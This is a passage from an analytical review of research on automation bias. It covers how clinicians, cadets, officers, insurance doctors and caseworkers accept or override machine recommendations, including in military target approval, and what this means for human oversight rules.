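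Moving towards the AI's estimate can be sensible, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates usually beats either one. People tend to move only about 30 percent of the way towards advice, which is less than they should. The result is worrying, however, because the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though less far, when it was worse than their own.

Even a small influence on an estimate can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted how often the AI led experts to change their answer about whether a sample met that threshold. In 560 assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. Software that improved the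 average casualty estimate could likewise put more strikes on the wrong side of the threshold for sending them to a higher authority.

The 38 harmful reversals among the 560 estimates give an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, in line with the 6 to 11 percent found in earlier medical research. This figure probably understates how persuasive wrong advice is, because the total includes cases where a harmful reversal was impossible, since the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. But some of the reversals might have happened without the AI's advice. Experts do not always give the same answer twice, and no one assessed the images a second time without the AI.

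More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. They reported their experience in four bands, and each higher band was associated with reliance 0.06 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Experts who had felt more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. An approver's confidence in a recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the approver has examined it independently.

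### Whether time pressure increases reliance

Several experiments support the idea that people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry, but the size of the effect and the harm it does are disputed.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs stayed on screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Seeing its answers improved their overall accuracy at all three viewing times, most at 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three.

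Relying more on the system was sensible in this situation. People usually get 20 to 30 percent of such comparisons wrong even without a rush, so someone who has had 2 seconds should give a lot of weight to a system that is wrong less than 8 percent of the time. Participants also couldn't look again, because the photographs disappeared before the system's answer arrived. The effect may depend on how hard the task is. In an earlier version with a different set of faces, Hua and colleagues saw the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because participants did so well unaided.

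Participants would have done better on average by accepting every answer the system gave. Their final answers were less accurate than the system alone, a result that several earlier face-matching experiments had also found. In those experiments, people failed to correct many errors and also overturned answers that were right. The override-rate formula shows how easily this happens. Review improves accuracy only if the errors it catches outnumber the good answers it spoils, which requires

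$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f,$$

where *f* is the chance that a reviewer overrides a right answer. With a system that is wrong 7.7 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors makes things worse if they also overturn more than about 4 percent of its correct answers. Targeting is not quite the same, because rejecting a valid target and approving a house full of civilians are not equally serious mistakes. A commander could accept a lot of wrongly rejected targets for the sake of stopping one strike on the wrong house. But this has to be an explicit choice, since a reviewer judged only on overall accuracy will be under pressure to agree with a good machine.

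*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier study by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied more and did as well as the aid or better. In a simulated search for targets in drone images, time pressure also made people depend more on the aid. Overall performance improved when the aid was highly reliable and declined when it was not.

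Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of their images. With the countdown, the weight participants gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. But there were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but with 19 widely scattered cases in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

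They also cite Rieger and Manzey (2022) as evidence that people can instead rely on automation less when time is short. Rieger and Manzey ran two experiments in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray of luggage. Time pressure made performance worse with or without the aid when the advice came before the participant's own inspection, but only without the aid when the advice came afterwards. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, contrary to what Rice and Keller's result would suggest.

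Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as reliance. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and raised the time pressure towards the end. Participants called on the automation significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem did not clearly change. Asking a machine for more options is different from accepting its answer unread. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured checking more directly. Participants had to uncover each part of an X-ray with a mouse, so the experiment recorded how much of the bag they had looked at before deciding. Hua and colleagues describe a similar comparison with medical X-rays, in which people searched less of the image when they were short of time and had an aid.

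Time pressure probably increases reliance when it makes people's own judgment worse, as it did with faces. Whether this causes more errors depends on how often the machine is wrong. None of these experiments reproduces a military queue. Rosbach and colleagues point out that in a real pathology department the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A person facing a queue can choose which items to skim, and every minute spent on one item delays all the others. The longest session, in Skitka's first cockpit experiment, lasted about 67 minutes without breaks. Fatigue after several nights of approving targets could make people's checking considerably worse.

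### Advice from language models

A language model gives advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons, and can answer objections. This could help a reviewer spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, following the model even when it was wrong.

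*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one or kept an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

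An officer who finds a case hard may ask for more time or a second opinion. If talking to the software makes the case feel easy, the officer has less reason to ask, and whoever supervises approvals loses a useful warning sign.

### What makes people check more

**Warning people about errors.** Skitka's crews made fewer commission errors after learning about the bias. A warning also affected how people checked advice in *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment in which participants chose job candidates with the help of an AI system's dashboard. In the first task, those warned that the system could make errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 in the control group, and clicked 22 times there instead of 12. They spent less time on the main pages at the same level of the dashboard, 121 seconds instead of 234. The warning seems to have changed where people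 looked more than how long they looked, which would suit an officer who has no extra time. Individuals varied widely, and more clicking does not guarantee better decisions.

Experiencing failures may work better than hearing about them. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes research in which people who experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though this did not eliminate the risk. A headquarters could give reviewers this experience through exercises in which the software is sometimes wrong. The effect may fade if reviewers then work for months with software that almost never fails.

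**Accountability.** In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held students accountable for different things. Those who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability has worked less consistently in other studies. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but accountability removed this difference.

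Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that telling professional pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their checking. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance did check more, but they may simply have been more careful people. Reminding participants of their responsibility did not significantly increase checking in the hiring experiment either.

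Pilots presumably already know that they answer for their aircraft, so one more reminder adds little. The same is likely true of an officer whose name goes on every approval. What the officer must answer for may matter more. If superiors ask about every delayed strike but seldom about a wrong identification, accountability will push the officer towards faster approval.

An explanation could let a reviewer see that the machine has relied on something irrelevant. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that explanations made healthcare workers think longer when they disagreed with a model. But it also cites evidence that explanations can make serious errors harder to detect, because they give an impression of rigor. The pathologists saw which cells the AI had counted, along with examples meant to explain its reasoning, and their estimates still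 moved toward its advice when that advice was wrong. Explanations also take time to read, and they are not an independent check on the machine.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding that automation bias is particularly strong where the screen encourages people to accept the default without justifying it or verifying it independently. Making approvers write a reason would at least end the imbalance in which only a refusal requires an explanation, but it would take up much of the review time at high volume. If approvers have 36 seconds per item, someone typing 40 words a minute would spend 30 of them on a twenty-word reason, so most people would paste in a standard sentence.

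**Answering before seeing the advice** forces a person to look at the evidence at least once and creates a record of what they thought before the machine could influence them. The luggage experiments suggest that it protects performance when time is short. It does not eliminate the machine's influence, since a wrong answer from the system made people matching faces less accurate even though they had answered for themselves moments earlier.

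It also gives up much of the time the software was supposed to save, because somebody has to make the whole judgment unaided. And it is hard to arrange for targets, since a reviewer who receives only buildings the software has nominated already knows the software's answer. The queue would have to include buildings it had not nominated. If these made up one item in five, the six reviewers with 120 nominations an hour would face 150 items an hour, and the time for each would fall from 3 minutes to 2.4.

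## Experiments with cadets, officers and the public on military tasks

Two studies of how people identify military aircraft had participants answer before they saw the machine's advice, which is easy in an experiment but would be hard in a headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia.

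Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practiced on five images without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they saw ten images with some of the aircraft's features obscured, and had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After most answers, they received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

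People with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time after advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know enough about AI to feel that they understand it, but not enough to recognize where it goes wrong.

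However, these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure over-reliance directly. On average, participants got 2.65 of the 5 practice images right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many probably had good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. People who got every practice image right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

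### How often cadets followed wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the five easier images. The harder images completely hid one of the three features that identified the aircraft, so participants could not always check the advice themselves.

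Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). Kahn and colleagues estimated higher rates, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, when they fitted a statistical model to the trials with wrong advice.

Both pairs of figures describe the same behavior. The 516 trials include those in which the AI's advice was right, where nobody could make this mistake. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, cadets had roughly 258 chances to follow wrong advice:

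$$\frac{20}{516} = 3.9\%, \qquad \frac{20}{258} = 7.8\%.$$

The same calculation for the public gives 18.0 percent. The model's results differ slightly because it also adjusts for things like age and practice scores.

The higher figures are the relevant ones for assessing how an approval step handles wrong recommendations. But they understate how many errors would get through, because they count only people who switched their answers. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft unaided and then received the same wrong answer from the AI was not counted, although in a headquarters that wrong target would still go forward.

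Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but their counts do not support this. The 236 cadets each saw five easier images, with AI advice on 44 percent of them, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The 516 trials in the paper's count therefore appear to be all those with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

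If the advice was right in about 258 trials, the cadets' 229 "rejections" would mean that they refused right advice 89 percent of the time. In most of these cases, the cadets probably agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but the problem seems bigger than that. The 45 percent is not a usable estimate of how often people reject good advice.

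### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the responsible use of AI. The cadets scored higher than the public on a 0-to-1 index of AI background (0.41 versus 0.25) and were less inclined to think AI is more accurate than people.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the experimenters described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference. The public barely distinguished between advisers described as extensively tested and those described as still undergoing testing. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated,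 although in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be right under either description. Similarly, a certificate of extensive testing helps an officer decide how much to trust software only if the tests resembled the war in which it is used.

The cadets' results may have other explanations. They got 77 percent of practice images right, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had less need of advice. They all came from one American institution, while the public sample came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious, since the reward was only 0.1 percent of the points in a course.

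The public also answered in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing the shape of a wing does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. But Horowitz and Kahn themselves theorize that exposure to AI changes how much people rely on it, so three years of chatbots could have made the public more gullible or more careful.

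The statistical model addresses some of these objections. The cadets still did better after it adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, AI background and attitudes to AI. None of these factors significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. That counts against the idea that the cadets did better simply because they knew more about AI, and it weakens the case for crediting their AI courses. Military training in general, motivation or selection could explain the remaining difference. Five practice images are also a crude measure of skill, so the model may not have fully removed the cadets' advantage. The cadets made only 20 errors, so their true error rate is uncertain. The model's 95 percent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

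### From ten aircraft to a queue of targets

There are several reasons not to expect a rate as low as 8 percent in targeting. That rate would be excellent, because if 30 of the 600 recommendations reaching the six reviewers each hour were wrong, only two or three would get through.

The most important difference from real approval is that every participant had to look at the aircraft and commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Few approvers do this, because they usually see the recommendation first. The evidence was also much simpler than the evidence that a building is a headquarters, because all the identifying features were in one image, next to a guide showing what to look for. Kahn and colleagues set aside the images in which people couldn't check the advice, which made their measure of bias cleaner but left out the situation of approvers who have no independent information.

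The AI was also wrong half the time, which is far too often to be realistic and gives an attentive user plenty of reason for suspicion, even without feedback. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, where only a few of the aid's instructions were wrong and students did not have to answer first, they followed 65 percent of the wrong ones. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment, who had no military training, followed about 18 percent. The tasks differ in many ways, but much of the cadets' good result may come from the design of the experiment rather than from what they learned at West Point.

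The cadets also had only ten images to review, and the median cadet finished the whole survey, including the questions about AI, in 12 minutes. Nobody had to choose between checking one aircraft thoroughly and getting to the next one, as someone working through a queue might.

The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to revise their answer.

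Finally, the cadets were students, not yet lieutenants. Serving targeting officers may be better at spotting a bad identification, but they may also have spent months with software that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the military.

### Labels that appear while a person decides

Some military software shows the machine's answer on the screen from the start. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds each, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee decided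 whether to shoot. The AI's on-screen labels were right, wrong or absent.

The labels had no significant effect. With clear footage, trainees made the correct decision about 79 percent of the time with correct labels, 78 percent with none and 76 percent with wrong ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so they ran a second round with darkened, blurred clips, but again found no significant effect.

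This is weak evidence that labels don't matter. Only 27 trainees took part in the second round. In one set of blurred clips, trainees had an estimated 87 percent chance of deciding correctly with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. This gap is large and in an implausible direction, yet it was not statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of similar size. Some trainees also found the clips slow, which gave them little reason to rely on the labels.

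Most of the trainees mistakenly shot someone holding a camera. With clear footage, their modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when a person in uniform held a rifle, but 32 percent when the person held an unusually shaped camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions overall, and trainees remained highly confident even when they were wrong.

Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. This was sensible, since half the labels were wrong, but it meant that correct labels could no longer help them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80 percent reliable in future experiments. That would be a harder test, because trainees would lose useful help if they ignored the labels and make mistakes if they followed all of them.

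### Israeli personnel judging proposed strikes

The experiments closest to actual target approval are the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

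Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and argues that legal scholars have too often assumed it without testing for it.

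This seriously challenges the claim that soldiers naturally defer to machines, because the participants were military personnel and were judging strikes rather than recognizing aircraft. But comparing two sources of advice does not measure how well people check either one. Suppose that, among strikes nobody should approve, personnel approved 70 percent of those proposed by human officers and 60 percent of those proposed by software. They would be more skeptical of the software but would still approve most of its bad strikes.

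The effect of extra detail is similarly hard to interpret. Participants may have used the details to judge each strike on its merits, as suggested by the abstract's claim that explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. The details may also have made participants more comfortable with the machine's proposals, whether or not those proposals were sound. Distinguishing these possibilities requires separate override rates for right and wrong recommendations.

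Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations, and considers the number of targets a more serious risk than bias. In his example, a human-led process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, so staff would receive a year's worth of targets every two days. Greater skepticism may not offset this increase. If reviewers used to approve 90 of the 100 and now approved only half of the software's proposals, they would still approve more than 9,000 a year. Shereshevsky presents this concern as theoretical, and leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

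### Officers' trust and what they approve

Surveys of American officers also show considerable skepticism. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate the people from whom the US military chooses its generals and admirals. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a hypothetical AI technology in a war against a major power, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied at random in features such as the technology's precision, its use and the expected civilian casualties.

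Officers trusted the technology more when it had a nonlethal role, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified targets. They also wanted it to spare civilians, protect their own troops, help the mission succeed and comply with international law. One officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems without an accountable human.

Nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities, took the same survey in November 2023. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with a less accurate system, particularly if the system contributed a lot to the mission. This is consistent with the West Point results, because someone may accept an inaccurate tool and then check its output carefully. It also suggests that the categories "cadets" and "officers" are too broad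 to predict how people will treat a machine's advice.

Lushenko sees these results as evidence against the idea that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the survey only recorded what officers say they want, and gave them no recommendation to approve or error to find. Lushenko (2023) had already warned, in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may authorize systems they distrust.

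Officers may do so because their superiors expect it. Lushenko points out that military leaders shape how their subordinates adopt AI and that people sometimes trust a system because they see others using it. An anonymous survey removes most of that pressure.

### Procedures and two kinds of shootdown

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the cadets' results that education and training can reduce at least some of the biases associated with AI, whereas much of the older literature on decisions in crises treats mental biases as innate and hard to change. They also identify bad procedures as a risk, though they do not claim it is larger than individual bias. Personnel under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants may approve its errors even if their own judgment is perfectly calibrated. Responsibility then lies with the senior commanders who wrote the orders. Kahn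 and colleagues see Israel's use of Lavender in roughly these terms, as a matter of the confidence levels that commanders accepted, and they doubt the early reports that reviewers had only seconds. They propose laboratory experiments with teams to test the effect of procedures, because people answering a survey alone have no commander to obey.

Air defense crews have made fatal mistakes both by overruling automated systems and by deferring to them. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgment. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents in the Iraq war, killing three people.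 Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The units' practice of defaulting to the automated settings made them worse.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use Army and Navy air defense as a case study and recommend a combination of training, better design and better procedures. Deferring to Aegis might have saved the airliner, while deferring to the Patriot system contributed to the deaths in 2003, so a general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would not have worked in both cases. Each crew had very little time to work out whether its system was right.

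## Civilian records of review times and override rates

Workplace records show how people review a machine's output when approving it is their daily work, whereas participants in experiments know they are being watched and most finish within an hour or two. Armies keep nearly all such records secret. Insurers and government agencies often try to do the same, but some of their records become available through lawsuits by patients and campaigners, audits, and employee leaks, and a few agencies share data with researchers.

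### Medical denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for certain tests and treatments. The software compares the diagnosis code on each bill with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers the test or treatment medically necessary. Cigna automatically pays claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor on its staff, who signs the denials.

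In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal records it had reviewed with The Capitol Forum, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials in ten seconds. Because the doctors signed in batches, they may not have looked at most of the claims at all.

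Cigna replies that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that its denials make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. The company says that patients have already had the treatment, that doctors in its network should not bill them for it, and that a doctor who entered the wrong code can resubmit the claim. It adds that the software only sorts codes, without AI or algorithms, and that medical directors do review the mismatches.

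Most of this concerns how much harm a wrong denial does and doesn't establish that anyone checked the denials. The 94 percent are claims that never reached a doctor. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives the relevant number, which is how often a medical director who received a mismatch decided to pay anyway.

At ten minutes each, reviewing Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 50,000 hours, the work of about 150 full-time doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that this would not be efficient.

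The savings on each claim were too small to pay for a real review. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without opening the patient's file. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said that processing a denial the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna added the test, and former employees said that nobody checked the resulting denials.

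Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer read the file and ruled for him seven months after the test. His case is little evidence of how often PxDx is wrong, but it suggests that adding a second approver from the same organization may not be enough, even if that person looks at the records.

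Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors operate the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that interpretation in March 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He wrote that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed some claims, along with three plaintiffs whose bills, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. He let the rest of the case continue but did not find that Cigna broke the law. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine medical necessity and again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

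By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides had not yet argued over whether the case can cover everyone affected. The court had set the trial for November 2027, and it may show how often the doctors disagreed with the software.

### Poland's unemployment categories

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices had to use software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software gave each answer to 24 questions 0 to 8 points and added them up. People with more than 22 points went into the second group, which could apply for the widest range of training and subsidized work. Those with more than 59 went into the third, which in practice had no access to most programs. This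 affected roughly 300,000 to 400,000 people a year.

Counselors could change the category, but they did so in well under 1 percent of cases. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, gathered statistics from 100 labor offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. Over-trust is only one possible explanation. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. The government also introduced the system partly because it thought counselors had too much discretion, so a low override rate was close to what it wanted.

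The rate may also understate how much counselors intervened. They filled in the answers to 16 of the 24 questions after talking to the person. A counselor who disliked the likely result could have recorded a different answer, and the statistics would not have counted this as an override. The same could happen in a headquarters if analysts adjusted their inputs until the software produced the target they expected, and the approval log alone would not show it.

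The software automatically gave every woman one extra point, a flaw that was almost impossible to catch by reviewing individual cases. A man with 59 points stayed in the second group, while a woman with otherwise identical answers had 60 and went into the third. Even a conscientious counselor looking at her file would have seen only a rather high score. The ministry kept the scoring secret until Panoptykon took it to court and won.

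Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the exclusion of the third group discriminatory, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the system violated data protection standards. These findings led the government to withdraw it in 2019. Both bodies had examined the system as a whole, while counselors had reviewed its individual decisions and accepted nearly all of them for five years.

### Reviewers who disagreed with the machine

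Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some inputs and display wrong scores. This accident worked much like a test with seeded errors.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions on these calls with their decisions on calls with correct scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In the override-rate formula, *d* was therefore larger than *f*, which is evidence of real review that the Cigna and Polish figures don't provide.

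A "wrong" score was one that differed from the model's intended output. The intended score could itself be wrong about the child, and the study doesn't show that workers caught those mistakes. They also missed some of the scores that differed from the intended output. But they had several advantages over Cigna's doctors. They heard what the caller said, which the software did not use, could look up the family's records, and had to make a decision about each call.

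Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors override these alerts so often that the problem looks like the opposite of rubber-stamping. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts.

Many of these overrides are sensible, since the software often warns about risks that the doctor already knows or that don't matter for the patient. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53 percent of alerts. Reviewers judged about 53 percent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts, so their high override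 rate did not show that they reviewed alerts carefully.

Busy doctors who dismiss drug alerts and those who sign insurance denials may both tend to choose whatever ends the task fastest. A prescriber can usually clear an alert with a click or two, while acting on it means choosing another drug. At Cigna, signing a denial took a click, while disagreeing would have meant opening a file. If this explanation is right, asking whether officers are inclined to trust machines is less useful than asking whether accepting or rejecting a recommendation takes them more work.

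### Appeals and newer records

Insurance appeals are one of the few places where someone reviews a machine-assisted decision again. Some figures from these appeals are alarming, but they are easy to misread.

UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, software that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports the complaint's claim that patients won about 90 percent of appeals but only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People often quote the 90 percent figure as an error rate, but patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than average. The other 9,980 denials could be much more accurate, though nobody has checked.

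The wider figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. Private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests to approve care in 2023. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. At least 300,000 denials were therefore reversed, or nearly a tenth of the total. Some reversals may have resulted from new documents rather than a mistake by the first reviewer.

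Potter, a prominent critic of the industry, also reports that internal documents from the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the software projected, and that those who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that the software is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. Even if it is only a guide, an employee with such a target has little authority to disagree with it. As of September 2026, the lawsuit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

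Software teams have seen a sudden increase in machine-written work, and their logs record how long it waits for approval. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams using AI heavily merged 98 percent more code changes, while review time rose 91 percent. Review time probably includes time spent waiting, so the increase isn't evidence that reviewers read more carefully. It suggests that overloaded reviewers don't always rush and may let the queue grow instead. Waiting is easier when the work is a new app feature than when it concerns a military target, such as a truck that may drive away in ten minutes.

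### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight can also legitimize a flawed system. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of whoever chose the software.

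Green does not conclude that machines should decide alone. He wants agencies to show, before adopting a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the human oversight they propose. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. In Poland, this process would have exposed the scoring before anyone used it.

The Allegheny results partly answer Green, since those workers noticed bad scores more often than chance. The Cigna case is a better answer, because it shows that a rule people often break can still be useful if somebody can enforce it. Patients could challenge PxDx in court because their plans required a medical director to make the decision. Without that requirement, Cigna could have let the software issue denials by itself, and the patients would have lost their main surviving argument.

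But Cigna had used PxDx for more than a decade before the leak, and all that time a doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgment. Green seems right about rules that require only a signature, but the answer to him works for rules that let outsiders find out what the signer did.

### What carries over to a military staff

The way an office organizes its work should affect reviews in a military headquarters much as it does at an insurer. If officers can approve targets in batches, have to justify only refusals, or receive monthly scores for speed, there is no obvious reason to expect them to behave differently from Cigna's doctors. Professional training is unlikely to prevent this by itself, because Cigna's medical directors had years of training and could not use it in 1.2 seconds.

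Higher stakes might make officers more careful. A person who would approve the denial of a vitamin D test without scrutiny might well hesitate before approving an air strike, and the Allegheny workers, whose decisions could also lead to a death, did use their own judgment. But an officer may have to review recommendations during an attack, and one who believes that delay will get soldiers killed has a reason to hurry that no civilian in these cases had.

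These offices also had no enemy trying to deceive their software. Doctors learn which billing codes get paid, and unemployed people could learn which answers helped them, but both groups were trying to get money or services. The Allegheny fault is the closest civilian equivalent to an enemy's deception, but it was an accident, so nobody had designed it to look convincing.

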